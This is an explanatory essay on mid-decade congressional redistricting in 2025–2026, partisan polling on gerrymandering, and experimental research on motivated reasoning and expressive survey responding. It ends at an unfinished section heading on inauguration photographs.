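The landslide also makes the election a poor test of whether gerrymandering helps the party that does it. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated in June that Democrats would have to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win the House, up from 3.1 points before the redraws. The extra 1.8 points did not change who controlled the House in 2026, but they could decide a close election. From the standpoint of a Republican who cares only about winning seats, the result does not show that the new maps were a mistake.

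### How voters' opinions moved

YouGov asked Americans the same questions on 1–4 August 2025, when the Texas map was still a proposal, and on 22–24 August, after the legislature had passed it. The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who gave each answer.

| | Early August | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| **Democrats:** gerrymandering is unfair | 82 | 84 |
| **Democrats:** retaliating against another state's gerrymander is fair | 27 | 50 |
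| **Democrats:** would support their state countering Texas | 40 | 53 |
| **Republicans:** gerrymandering is unfair | 72 | 57 |
| **Republicans:** would support their state countering California | 33 | 40 |

Each survey had 1,116 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change of less than roughly 10 points within a single party could be due to chance. The rise in Republican support for countering California is therefore uncertain, but the other changes in the table are probably real.

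Democrats condemned gerrymandering as widely as before but became much more willing to retaliate against it. This would happen if they held a conditional principle, such as that gerrymandering is wrong unless the other party does it first. Independents and Republicans also became more likely to call retaliation fair. Party interest does not easily explain that change, since mostly Democrats were proposing to retaliate.

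The timing fits less well, because in early August YouGov had already asked people what they would support *if* Texas adopted its map. Anyone with a settled conditional principle could have said yes then, and the legislature's vote should not have changed their answer. Some Democrats may have needed to see Texas act before they took the question seriously. Others may have followed Newsom, who spent those weeks campaigning for a new map. The survey cannot distinguish people who worked out what their principle required from people who adopted a principle once their party needed it.

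The shift in Republican opinion is harder to excuse. The share of Republicans who called gerrymandering unfair fell by 15 points in three weeks, just as their own party was doing it. Republicans could want to retaliate against California without changing their minds about gerrymandering in general. Motivated reasoning would explain the shift, but so would answering pollsters out of party loyalty. Still, few Republicans called gerrymandering fair, and many seem to have stopped condemning it without being ready to defend it.

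### Polls that seem to disagree

That November, Politico reported a poll under the headline "Americans don't just tolerate gerrymandering — they back it". Among people planning to vote Democratic, 54 per cent supported redrawing districts to gain an advantage over Republicans, and 53 per cent of those planning to vote Republican supported doing the same to Democrats. Particle.news' *Polls Show Partisan Support for Gerrymandering and Broad Opposition to Mid‑Decade Redraws* reported that redrawing to "neutralize" the other party was more popular, with 68 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans in favour. A conditional principle could justify neutralizing a rival's gerrymander but not seeking an advantage, so the majorities for seeking one look more like opportunism.

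McCormick, in *Is Politico's Gerrymandering Poll and Analysis Misleading?*, objects that the pollsters asked only partisans the question about advantage, and only about their own party. The pollsters did ask all 2,098 respondents who should draw maps. Thirty-eight per cent chose an independent process, 34 per cent chose legislatures with voters' approval, and 7 per cent chose legislatures alone. McCormick is right that the headline should have said "partisans", not "Americans". But she goes too far in treating the 34 per cent as opponents of partisan maps, because Proposition 50 was a partisan map that legislators drew and voters approved.

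The pollsters also ran something close to a reversal test by asking everyone how Democrats should respond if Republicans gerrymandered first, and how Republicans should respond if Democrats did.

| Best response | Republicans went first | Democrats went first |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenge the maps in court** | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| **Redraw to neutralize the effect** | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| **Redraw to gain an advantage** | 19.3 | 16.0 |
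| **Don't know** | 31.3 | 33.5 |

These percentages are nearly the same in both directions, but that doesn't show that individuals were even-handed. The totals could still match if every Democrat favoured only Democratic retaliation and every Republican favoured only Republican retaliation.

In the same month, Marquette Law School (2025) found that at least 68 per cent of each party's supporters opposed mid-decade redistricting. Many people evidently oppose the practice when a pollster describes it neutrally but support it when told it helps their side. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Voters Overwhelmingly Oppose Mid-Decade Gerrymandering*, Republican opposition had risen since September and Democratic opposition had fallen. In between, California had passed a map that hurt Republicans. Each party's supporters moved in the direction that suited them, although Democrats could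 again say that they were only responding to Texas.

Polls in 2026 found a similar mixture. In April, YouGov's *Most Americans say partisan gerrymandering should not be allowed* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Democrats and 69 per cent of Republicans said states should not be allowed to gerrymander. Earlier that month, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether it was appropriate for one state to skew its districts to balance another's. Democrats said yes by 42 to 35 per cent, and Republicans said no by 45 to 32. In May, after the *Callais* decision, YouGov (2026) found that 37 per cent of Americans thought such retaliation was justified and 27 per cent did not. In June, a poll in Columbia Gorge News (2026) found that half of registered voters wanted redrawing only once a decade unless a court ordered it, while a third would let states redraw earlier if they thought their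 maps were unfair or outdated.

Many of these opinions are probably not very firm. Good Authority's *Americans hate gerrymandering* describes a 2022 survey by Peter McLaughlin and colleagues in which only 36 per cent of people knew who drew the districts in their state. People were most satisfied with the process where their own party's legislators, rather than an independent commission, had drawn the map. More encouragingly, research by Devin McCarthy found that majorities preferred fair maps to gerrymanders that would help their party.

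Real votes have greater consequences for the parties than survey answers do. Californians and Virginians approved maps that Democrats had presented as retaliation. In November 2026 more than 60 per cent of Missouri voters rejected a Republican map that was not retaliation, in a state that Trump had won easily two years earlier. We would expect these results if many voters forgive a party for retaliating but not for starting the fight. But Democrats were doing well in elections throughout this period, and all three results helped them, so party interest also explains part of the pattern. It explains Missouri least well, because a majority that large must have included some people who usually vote Republican.

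### Politicians who redrew and politicians who refused

Trump said openly that he wanted more seats, so the charge of bad faith does not fit him well. It fits Texas's officials better, because the change in their justification for the new map suggests opportunism. Abbott at first presented the redraw as a response to a Justice Department letter about racially discriminatory districts, but when opponents sued over race, the state defended the map as partisan.

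Newsom has a stronger claim to have acted on a conditional principle. He announced his condition before Texas acted, targeted the same number of seats, and asked voters to suspend the commission's map only until the end of the decade. Virginia's Democrats also wrote a condition into their amendment, which let legislators redraw only if another state had done so first. Their target of up to four seats looks excessive compared with the one North Carolina had sought, but not compared with the national totals. According to Brookings, the redraws up to that point might have produced nine new Republican seats and ten new Democratic ones.

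None of this proves that Democrats would have kept to the old schedule if Texas had. Democrats had gerrymandered too. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* found detectable gerrymanders in 15 states after the 2020 census, seven of which favoured Democrats. Retaliation also served the party's interest, so an opportunist in Newsom's position would have done the same.

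Refusals are more informative, because a politician who refuses gives something up. On 11 December 2025, 21 Republicans in Indiana's Senate joined all ten Democrats to reject a map that would have made both of the state's Democratic seats solidly Republican. Trump had threatened to support primary challengers against those who resisted, and five of the Republicans who voted no lost their primaries in 2026. Opportunism does not easily explain a vote that put their careers at risk. But they may have objected to the timing or to pressure from Washington rather than to gerrymandering itself, since they kept a map that already gave Republicans seven of nine seats.

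In South Carolina, 12 Republican senators helped block a redraw in May 2026. One of them, Richard Cash, said that neither his conscience nor common sense would let him stop an election in which people were already voting. Following that procedural principle meant giving up a possible seat for his party. The majority leader, Shane Massey, gave a more practical reason, warning that a state with no Democrats in Congress would lose influence the next time a Democrat was president.

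Some Democrats held back too. Bill Ferguson, the president of Maryland's Senate, refused to hold a vote on a map meant to flip the state's only Republican seat. He feared that a court would strike it down and Democrats could end up losing seats. After *Callais*, he supported changing the state constitution to reduce that risk, so he seems to have refused at least as much out of prudence as out of principle.

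A politician's complaint is weaker evidence of principle when the rule he wants would have protected him. *Drawing blood* (2025) recounts that Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, sought a national ban on redrawing maps between censuses after Democrats had broken up his district. He may well have believed in the ban, but self-interest gave him a reason to propose it either way.

### A ban or another round

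Since the election, leaders in both parties have been less eager to redraw. Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, called for a new map in 2025 but has since said that only "an idiot" would expect another attempt in the next session, according to National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026). The Democratic governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania have said they have no plans to redraw. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, disagrees. He said it would not be smart to "put our weapons down", according to ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026). Maryland voters have just made a redraw legally easier.

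This restraint may not last. Republicans' new maps failed to save their House majority, and Democrats have just won so many seats that they have fewer left to gain. Each party could decide that another round is not worth the trouble for now without trusting the other or accepting a rule. Before the election, Wolf (2026), in *How the midterms will determine the next phase of the redistricting wars*, counted up to 12 states where Democrats could redraw districts before 2028 and 16 where Republicans could.

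Hakeem Jeffries, who will become Speaker of the House in January, has promised legislation within a year against partisan gerrymandering and against redrawing between censuses, but says that Democrats are "not going to unilaterally disarm" if Republicans continue. His critics can point out that he pressed Illinois and Maryland to redraw and celebrated Virginia's vote as "maximum warfare". He is not contradicting himself if his principle is conditional on Republicans stopping too, and a party can reasonably prefer a rule that binds everyone to one that binds only itself.

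Proposing the ban is only weak evidence that Jeffries holds the principle behind it. Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him would take the votes of about 33 House Republicans and two-thirds of the Senate. Jeffries can therefore support the ban without expecting Democrats to give anything up. His support would be stronger evidence if Democrats won the presidency in 2028 and he still wanted a ban that applied to Democratic maps in states such as Illinois.

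His condition could be tested sooner. If Republicans stop redrawing, a Democrat who has promised only to retaliate should stop too. Wisconsin complicates this because Democrats there regard the current map as an old Republican gerrymander and will control the state government from January. David Crowley, the incoming governor, has said he would sign a new map, although Democrats gained two House seats under the existing one. Democrats could credibly call a new map a repair if it gave each party about half the seats in this evenly divided state, but not if it locked in a large Democratic majority.

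## Is partisan disagreement evidence of motivated reasoning?

If Wisconsin's Democrats redraw the state's congressional map, they will probably call it a repair and Republicans will call it a power grab. Each side will suspect the other of motivated reasoning. In experiments since the 1970s, psychologists have often found that people judge evidence more favorably when it suits them. Critics accept most of these results but argue that people who cared only about the truth would often behave the same way.

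### The classic experiments

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two fictional studies of whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method supported deterrence, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

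Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was more convincing and better conducted. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed, even though they had all seen the same mixed evidence.

The evidence that the students moved apart is weaker than the evidence that they judged the studies differently, because it relies on their own reports of how their views had changed. People can also disparage evidence and still learn from it. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of research linking coffee to a disease than other readers were. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that these women still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

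Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) studied how people respond to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants chose which arguments to read on one issue and read arguments from both sides on the other. Taber and Lodge reported that people looked for arguments that supported their existing view (confirmation bias), rated those arguments as stronger (a prior attitude effect), and put more effort into arguing against opposing ones (disconfirmation bias). Participants who did best on a quiz about politics tended to become the most extreme in their views.

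Mistakes are easier to identify when a problem has a correct answer. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults such a problem in 2013. Some saw results from a fictional skin cream trial and had to say whether the cream made rashes better or worse. Others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns and had to say whether it raised or lowered crime. The table shows how the gun problem works, with figures from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

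| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cities with gun control** | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| **Cities without gun control** | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so the data favour gun control. Someone in a hurry might instead notice that crime rose in most of the cities with gun control, or that it rose in 223 of them but in only 107 of the others. Either comparison suggests that gun control raises crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, so that the correct answer suited the other side.

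People with better number skills did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the most numerate people used their skill selectively. On this account, a numerate conservative checks the arithmetic only when the numbers at first seem to favour gun control.

### How unbiased people can disagree about the same evidence

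Suppose Ann and Ben each give a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and then a newspaper asserts it. Ann thinks the newspaper would assert the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Ben thinks the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because he believes the newspaper prefers stories that mislead people. Bayes' rule gives their new beliefs:

Ann: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

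Ben: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

Ann moves to 90 per cent and Ben to 40 per cent. They began in agreement, read the same words and moved in opposite directions, though neither cared whether the claim was true. If Ann were a Democrat, Ben a Republican and the newspaper liberal, an experimenter might conclude that both were reasoning from their party's interest. Ben may be wrong about the newspaper, but the experimenter can't tell that from his reaction to one story without knowing the newspaper's record and what Ben knew about it.

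People can also have good reason to be harder on studies that contradict their beliefs, just as someone whose freezer thermometer reads 30 degrees can reasonably suspect the thermometer. Suppose a student is 90 per cent sure that executions deter murder, and thinks that any given study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study always finds the truth, and a worthless one is no better than a coin toss. She should then put the chance that a study is sound at 64 per cent if it finds deterrence, but at only 17 per cent if it finds none.

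This explains why the students in 1979 rated the studies differently, but not why they would have moved apart. The two findings should cancel out and leave the student in the example at 90 per cent, where she started. If the real students did become more extreme, their prior beliefs about deterrence cannot be the whole explanation.

Druckman and McGrath (2018) apply the objection to research on climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. They distinguish a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, from an accuracy motive, the wish to reach the correct one. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans that humans were changing the climate, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have rejected the message because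 they disliked its conclusion, or because they wanted the truth but had little trust in climate scientists.

Even people who move away from a message may want to be accurate. If a listener thinks a politician is well informed but has interests opposite to their own, the politician's support for a bill is a reason to oppose it. Druckman and McGrath claim only that most studies of climate opinion cannot distinguish directional motives from differences in trust, not that directional motives are rare. The distinction matters for persuasion because a more credible messenger could convince a sceptic who distrusts scientists, but might make no difference to one who is determined to reject the conclusion.

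Tappin and colleagues make a related criticism of experiments that vary whether information makes a person's party look good or bad. Partisans differ in what they have read and heard as well as in what they want. Information that makes the Republican Party look bad will usually also contradict what a Republican already believes, so the experiment changes both how welcome the information is and how well it fits his existing beliefs.

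But the distrust may itself come from motivated reasoning. A Republican may have lost faith in climate scientists because he disliked what they said, and an experiment on his response to a message today can't detect that earlier bias. Researchers also disagree about what counts as biased reasoning. Druckman and McGrath hold that someone who wants to be accurate judges a study without regard to what she already believes about the question. By that standard, the student in the death-penalty example would be biased, even though she follows Bayes' rule exactly.

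### Philosophers on rational polarization

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly tried to explain how reasonable people could move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence. He argued that people who examine an unwelcome study closely end up with more evidence than they began with. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that found none. She spends an hour on the second and notices that the states it compared also differed in their policing, which gives her a reason to discount it. If she spent only five minutes on the first, she may know of nothing wrong with it. Given everything she knows, it is reasonable for her to become more confident in her view. Spending more time on surprising results isn't obviously wrong either, since scientists do it too.

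But she also knows that she spent her time on the unwelcome study. An hour with the welcome one might have turned up just as many flaws, and she should allow for that. Kelly accepts that people who notice this pattern in their own thinking have a reason to be less confident. His argument therefore works best for people who have not noticed it. An experienced politician has less excuse for not noticing, since opponents point out the flaws in his favourite evidence all the time.

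Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that people can polarize rationally even when they can see it coming. He uses puzzles like P_A_ET, in which the task is to see whether letters can complete a word ("planet"). Suppose someone tosses a coin and shows you a string that has a solution if the coin landed heads and has none if it landed tails. You find half of the solutions that exist. If you find a word, you know that the coin landed heads. If you don't, Bayes' rule puts the chance of heads at one third. You find a word a quarter of the time, so your average confidence in heads is:

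1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

An ordinary Bayesian therefore can't expect to become more confident of heads. But when you fail to find a word, it is hard to know how much that should count against heads, because something about the string may have looked promising. Dorst argues that this uncertainty can make it rational to respond more cautiously to a failed search than to a successful one. If, to take an invented figure, your confidence in heads were 40 per cent after a failed search, your average confidence across failed and successful searches would be 55 per cent. Someone whose strings had a solution only after tails would, on average, become more confident of tails.

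Looking for flaws in an argument is similar. A flaw is usually easy to recognise once found, but someone who finds none may just have missed it. People who search the other side's arguments for flaws could therefore drift towards their own side without wanting to. An orthodox Bayesian will reply that 40 per cent is too high, and that someone who knows how often she misses a word should correct for it. Even if Dorst is right that the drift can be rational, he has shown only that partisans *could* polarize this way. Whether they do depends on how they choose what to examine, and party loyalty could easily influence that choice.

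### Tests that separate motives from prior beliefs

In *The Fake News Effect* (2022), Thaler avoids the problem of prior beliefs by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. One of his questions stated that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Obama took office, and asked for the figure in 2016. Participants guessed a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that the source was always right.

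A Republican who guesses 60 has said that a higher answer is as likely as a lower one. Both messages are therefore equally likely from either source, and neither should affect how much he trusts the source. But he may *want* the rate to have risen under Obama. Thaler models motivated reasoning as an additional term in Bayes' rule:

odds after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

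The likelihood ratio here is 1, so any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages points to the motive factor.

Thaler ran the experiment online with about 1,000 Americans. On nine political topics, including guns, climate change and racial discrimination, they rated messages favouring their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other side. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between, so people seemed to trust welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

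The effect is moderate. If average trust were 54.5 per cent for welcome messages and 45.5 per cent for unwelcome ones, the motive would influence people about as much as evidence that was 1.2 times as likely to come from the truthful source as from the false one. Evidence of that strength is weak, but many small distortions in the same direction could add up.

Participants also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones. This is because someone whose politics made his guess too high will welcome a message that the answer is higher still, and that message comes from the source that is always wrong. Some participants also changed their guesses after reading the messages, even though the messages contained no useful information, and they were more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it.

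The test works only if participants' guesses reflect what they believe. Thaler checked whether people had misreported their guesses or misunderstood the two sources and concluded that neither was likely to explain the results. A sceptic could still suggest that the message prompted people to reconsider and recall facts they had heard from their own side. In that case, their guesses would not have captured everything they knew, and part of the 9 points would reflect knowledge instead of desire.

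*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) relies on the principle that the order in which a Bayesian learns two facts should not affect her final belief. But if people want their party to be right, knowing its position might make them pay more attention to arguments that support it. A party's endorsement would then matter more if they saw it before the arguments than after.

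Little and Nunnari tested this with 1,500 American partisans and six real ballot proposals, such as a 2024 plan to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposal, so they could truthfully show participants either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, and the order varied at random.

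People showed many familiar signs of bias. They rated reasons that matched their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their support by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable rather than an unfavourable reason. But endorsements had no more influence when they came first. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of even 1 point. People were also not clearly better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

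Little and Nunnari's results suggest that people may follow their party because they think it tends to support good policies, without distorting the arguments they read. But the test cannot detect a motive that had already shaped how much people trusted their party. The proposals were also unfamiliar and did not belong to either party, whereas Thaler asked about issues that had divided the parties for years. This may be why he found motivated reasoning and Little and Nunnari did not.

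Their other experiment removed party cues. Another 1,500 people considered three of the proposals and wrote an argument for a randomly assigned side of each. They could earn a bonus if the argument was persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards.

People who learned which side they would argue only after seeing the information still came to favour that side. Arguing for a proposal instead of against it raised their support by about 7 points, compared with nearly 12 points among people who saw the same kind of information but knew their side from the start. Those who knew from the start also used more of the information that helped their side, which suggests they had paid more attention to it. Evidence from the memory test was too weak to confirm this.

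This is closer to a senator's situation than most experiments on motivated reasoning are. After Ginsburg died, Republican senators knew which side they would be arguing before they looked up the precedents. Little and Nunnari suggest that researchers worried about democracy should study politicians and activists more, because these people spend so much time arguing. But the participants in their experiment were ordinary people with a few dollars at stake. Practice might make politicians better at arguing for a position without believing it, or better at convincing themselves of it.

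In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026), Tyler Hubeny, Lea Nahon and Bertram Gawronski asked whether people accept claims that favour their group because they want to protect its image or because they have heard different facts. Democrats and Republicans differ in both respects, so the researchers created new groups. They gave Americans a fake personality test and then told them that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, which was decided at random. Participants judged whether statements were true, for example that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

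Random assignment should have made the teams equally knowledgeable on average. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* reports that people still accepted more statements that favoured their own team. It reports over 600 participants, while ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation* reports 1,400.

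The researchers separated people's ability to tell true statements from false ones from their general willingness to accept statements. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone on Team Spain accepts 70 per cent of true statements and 40 per cent of false ones when the statements favour Spain, but 60 and 30 per cent when they favour Greece. He tells true from false about equally well in both cases, but accepts statements more readily when they favour Spain. The experiment found this kind of shift.

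This is good evidence that loyalty can bias judgement even when both sides know the same things. It can't show how much of the disagreement between real Democrats and Republicans comes from loyalty, because they also differ in what they know. Some participants may also have been cheering for their team instead of saying what they believed, which is a problem for political surveys too.

Financial interest can influence beliefs even when no group is involved. In a laboratory experiment in Qiao (2026), *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, participants saw a ball and judged which of two urns it had come from. There were two possible accounts of what the urns contained. Paying people more if a particular urn had been chosen raised their belief in that urn by only 1.7 percentage points overall. The effect was 8.4 points among people who tended to adopt whichever account fitted the ball best, and close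 to zero among those who weighed both accounts. If politics works similarly, people who settle on a single account of the other party may be especially prone to motivated reasoning. But judging urns is very different from judging political questions, and Qiao notes that similar experiments have had mixed results.

### Does reasoning ability make partisans more biased?

Kahan's finding about numerate people became famous because it implied that better education could make political disagreement worse. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results.

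In one of the failures, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning but no sign that it was worse among numerate people. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of its problems, even though the pandemic had become highly political.

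Kahan objected to calling Ballarini and Sloman's study a "replication". In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told them that it differed from his own study in the number of participants and their range of numeracy and ideology. His objection was reasonable because a sample with few highly numerate partisans could easily miss an effect concentrated among them.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet it. They used a panel representative of the American population, after one of the original authors had agreed that it was suitable. They had 2,355 participants, more than twice as many as Kahan's study. Each participant read a data table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers Kahan had used.

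Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the bias seemed larger among less numerate participants. A congenial answer raised their accuracy by 19 points but made no clear difference for more numerate participants. These results are strong evidence against the claim that numeracy generally worsens bias.

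It is not evidence that political bias is absent. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the policy's effects, the 9-point gap fell only to about 8 points. They regard this as support for some kind of motivated processing. But a survey can measure prior beliefs only roughly, so those beliefs could still explain part of the remaining gap.

Some people may also rely on their existing beliefs because the arithmetic is hard. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people in the United Kingdom a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants did better when the answer suited their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Making the calculation easier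 should have helped less if people were determined to reach a particular conclusion. But such a motive may affect people's reasoning only when the evidence is unclear, and few people would misjudge which of two percentages is larger.

Tappin and colleagues measured analytic thinking, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, with puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants also rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, including one that wages had risen in Obama's final four years. After each rating, they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was correct two thirds of the time. They later rated the statements again.

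Bayes' rule determines what the second rating should be. Someone who gives a statement a 60 per cent chance and then sees "true" should move to:

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75 per cent

In experiments with 501 and 1,004 Americans, people who did better on the puzzles came closer to the Bayesian answer. The relationship was weak but appeared in both experiments. Participants with low scores tended to move too far towards unwelcome signals and not far enough towards welcome ones, a mistake that those with high scores mostly avoided. So high scorers responded more to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than other participants did, which would look like greater bias without the comparison with Bayes' rule.

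In the second experiment, Tappin and colleagues asked participants to estimate how accurate the signals were instead of telling them. This mattered because analytic people might judge the evidence in a biased way and then update correctly from that judgment. The main result was the same, although participants in general updated much less than their own estimates required, so people can be slow to change their minds without being politically biased.

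These experiments used partisan statements, but none about disputes as entrenched as abortion or gun control. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that analytic thinking might still make bias worse in such disputes, though Stagnaro's results make that less likely for gun control. In surveys, the best-informed and most educated partisans still often disagree the most. They may simply know more about what their party thinks, or have read more from its side.

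### Are the two parties equally biased?

Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019). In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics. Both groups judged the information more favourably when it did. The average correlation between information suiting someone's politics and being judged favourably was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The overall effect was about half a standard deviation.

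Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that this did not show that the two sides were equally biased. One of their objections was that the experiments often could not separate bias from reasonable reliance on earlier beliefs. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each rate a climate study that supports their view 20 points above one that contradicts it. If the liberal's opinion rests on a large body of good research and the conservative's on a few misleading articles, the 20-point gap may be justified for the liberal but not for the conservative. On a different issue, the conservative might have better grounds. Baron and Jost also cited other research in which conservatives scored higher on measures such as dogmatism.

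Ditto and colleagues answered that no single experiment can rule out every innocent explanation, but the same pattern across so many topics still suggests bias on both sides. That is a fair argument that both sides are biased, but if the experiments can't measure how much of each side's reaction is biased, they can't show that the two sides are equally biased. Evidence that conservatives are more dogmatic has a similar weakness, because a questionnaire about people's general habits of thought doesn't show how they treat a particular piece of evidence.

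Newer experiments that control better for prior beliefs have not found a clear difference between the parties. Little and Nunnari did not find much variation by party in either of their experiments. Stagnaro and colleagues found that numeracy did not worsen bias among liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans. None of these experiments was designed mainly to compare the parties, and small differences would have been easy to miss.

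Democrats and Republicans could reason in the same way and still not be equally wrong. After the 2020 election, people in both parties heard from their own leaders that their candidate had won. Democrats and Republicans who trusted their leaders equally would have ended up with opposite beliefs, and only the Democrats' belief would have been true.

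## Do partisans believe the positions they take, and does bias pay?

After the 2020 election, strong majorities of Republicans told pollsters that they believed Donald Trump's claims of fraud, but some commentators doubted that they all meant it. Survey respondents face no penalty for a wrong answer, so a Republican who privately accepts that Biden won can say otherwise to support his side. Political scientists call this expressive responding. If it is common, surveys exaggerate how much the parties disagree about facts, and some of what looks like motivated reasoning is closer to a show of party support.

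### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers can discourage partisan cheering by paying people for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and placed each answer on a scale from most Democratic to most Republican. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked about unemployment, the federal debt and other economic facts during George W. Bush's presidency. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of a person's party minus the percentage that erred against it. The table shows both sets of results. The figures for Bullock's experiments come from Malka and Adelman's critical review, *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022).

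| Experiment | Treatment | Partisan gap without it | Partisan gap with it | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bullock, first** | Prize draw entries for correct answers | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| **Bullock, second** | Payment for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| **Bullock, second** | Payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 | 81% |
| **Prior, 2004** | $1 per correct answer | 12.9 | 8.1 | 37% |
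| **Prior, 2008** | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 | 3.8 | 62% |
| **Prior, 2008** | A request to be accurate | 9.9 | 3.4 | 66% |

Prior and colleagues called their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy", but payment can shrink the gap even when people weren't lying. A Democrat asked about unemployment in 2008 might know the figure and exaggerate it, in which case payment gives her a reason to stop. Or she might have no idea and guess that it is high because a Republican is president, in which case payment gives her a reason to think harder.

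The 81 per cent figure is especially hard to interpret. When Bullock and colleagues paid for "don't know", people chose it about half the time, and the researchers placed those answers at the middle of the scale. Someone who would otherwise have guessed honestly, based on trust in her party, could take the guaranteed payment instead.

The political scientist Adam Berinsky has raised a different doubt, that people may give the answer they think the researcher counts as correct. A Republican who believed that the government was faking the unemployment figures under Obama could still earn the money by reporting the official number. His answer would then be less partisan but also less sincere. Bullock and Gabriel Lenz later argued that this is unlikely to explain results from a balanced set of questions. Prior's experiment also helps to answer Berinsky, because asking people to be accurate worked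 as well as offering them $2, and it gave them no reward for guessing what the researchers believed. However, a similar request had no clear effect in Bullock's experiment.

Most of these questions were about matters that partisans were not fighting over. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid for correct answers to more divisive ones, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. The gaps between Democrats' and Republicans' answers were mostly between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by about a third. It did not reduce the gaps on questions about COVID-19. Hunt Allcott and colleagues also found that payment did not bring the two parties' predictions of COVID cases closer together in April 2020. Mobile phone location data showed that people in Republican counties kept less distance from one another than people in Democratic counties, after allowing for other differences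 between the counties, so they seem to have been acting on what they told pollsters.

Belief that the election was stolen also looks mostly sincere. Graham and Yair (2023) tried five ways of getting Republicans to drop an insincere answer, and none revealed expressive responding. People who were confident that the election had been stolen also tended to stay confident over time.

### The inauguration photographs

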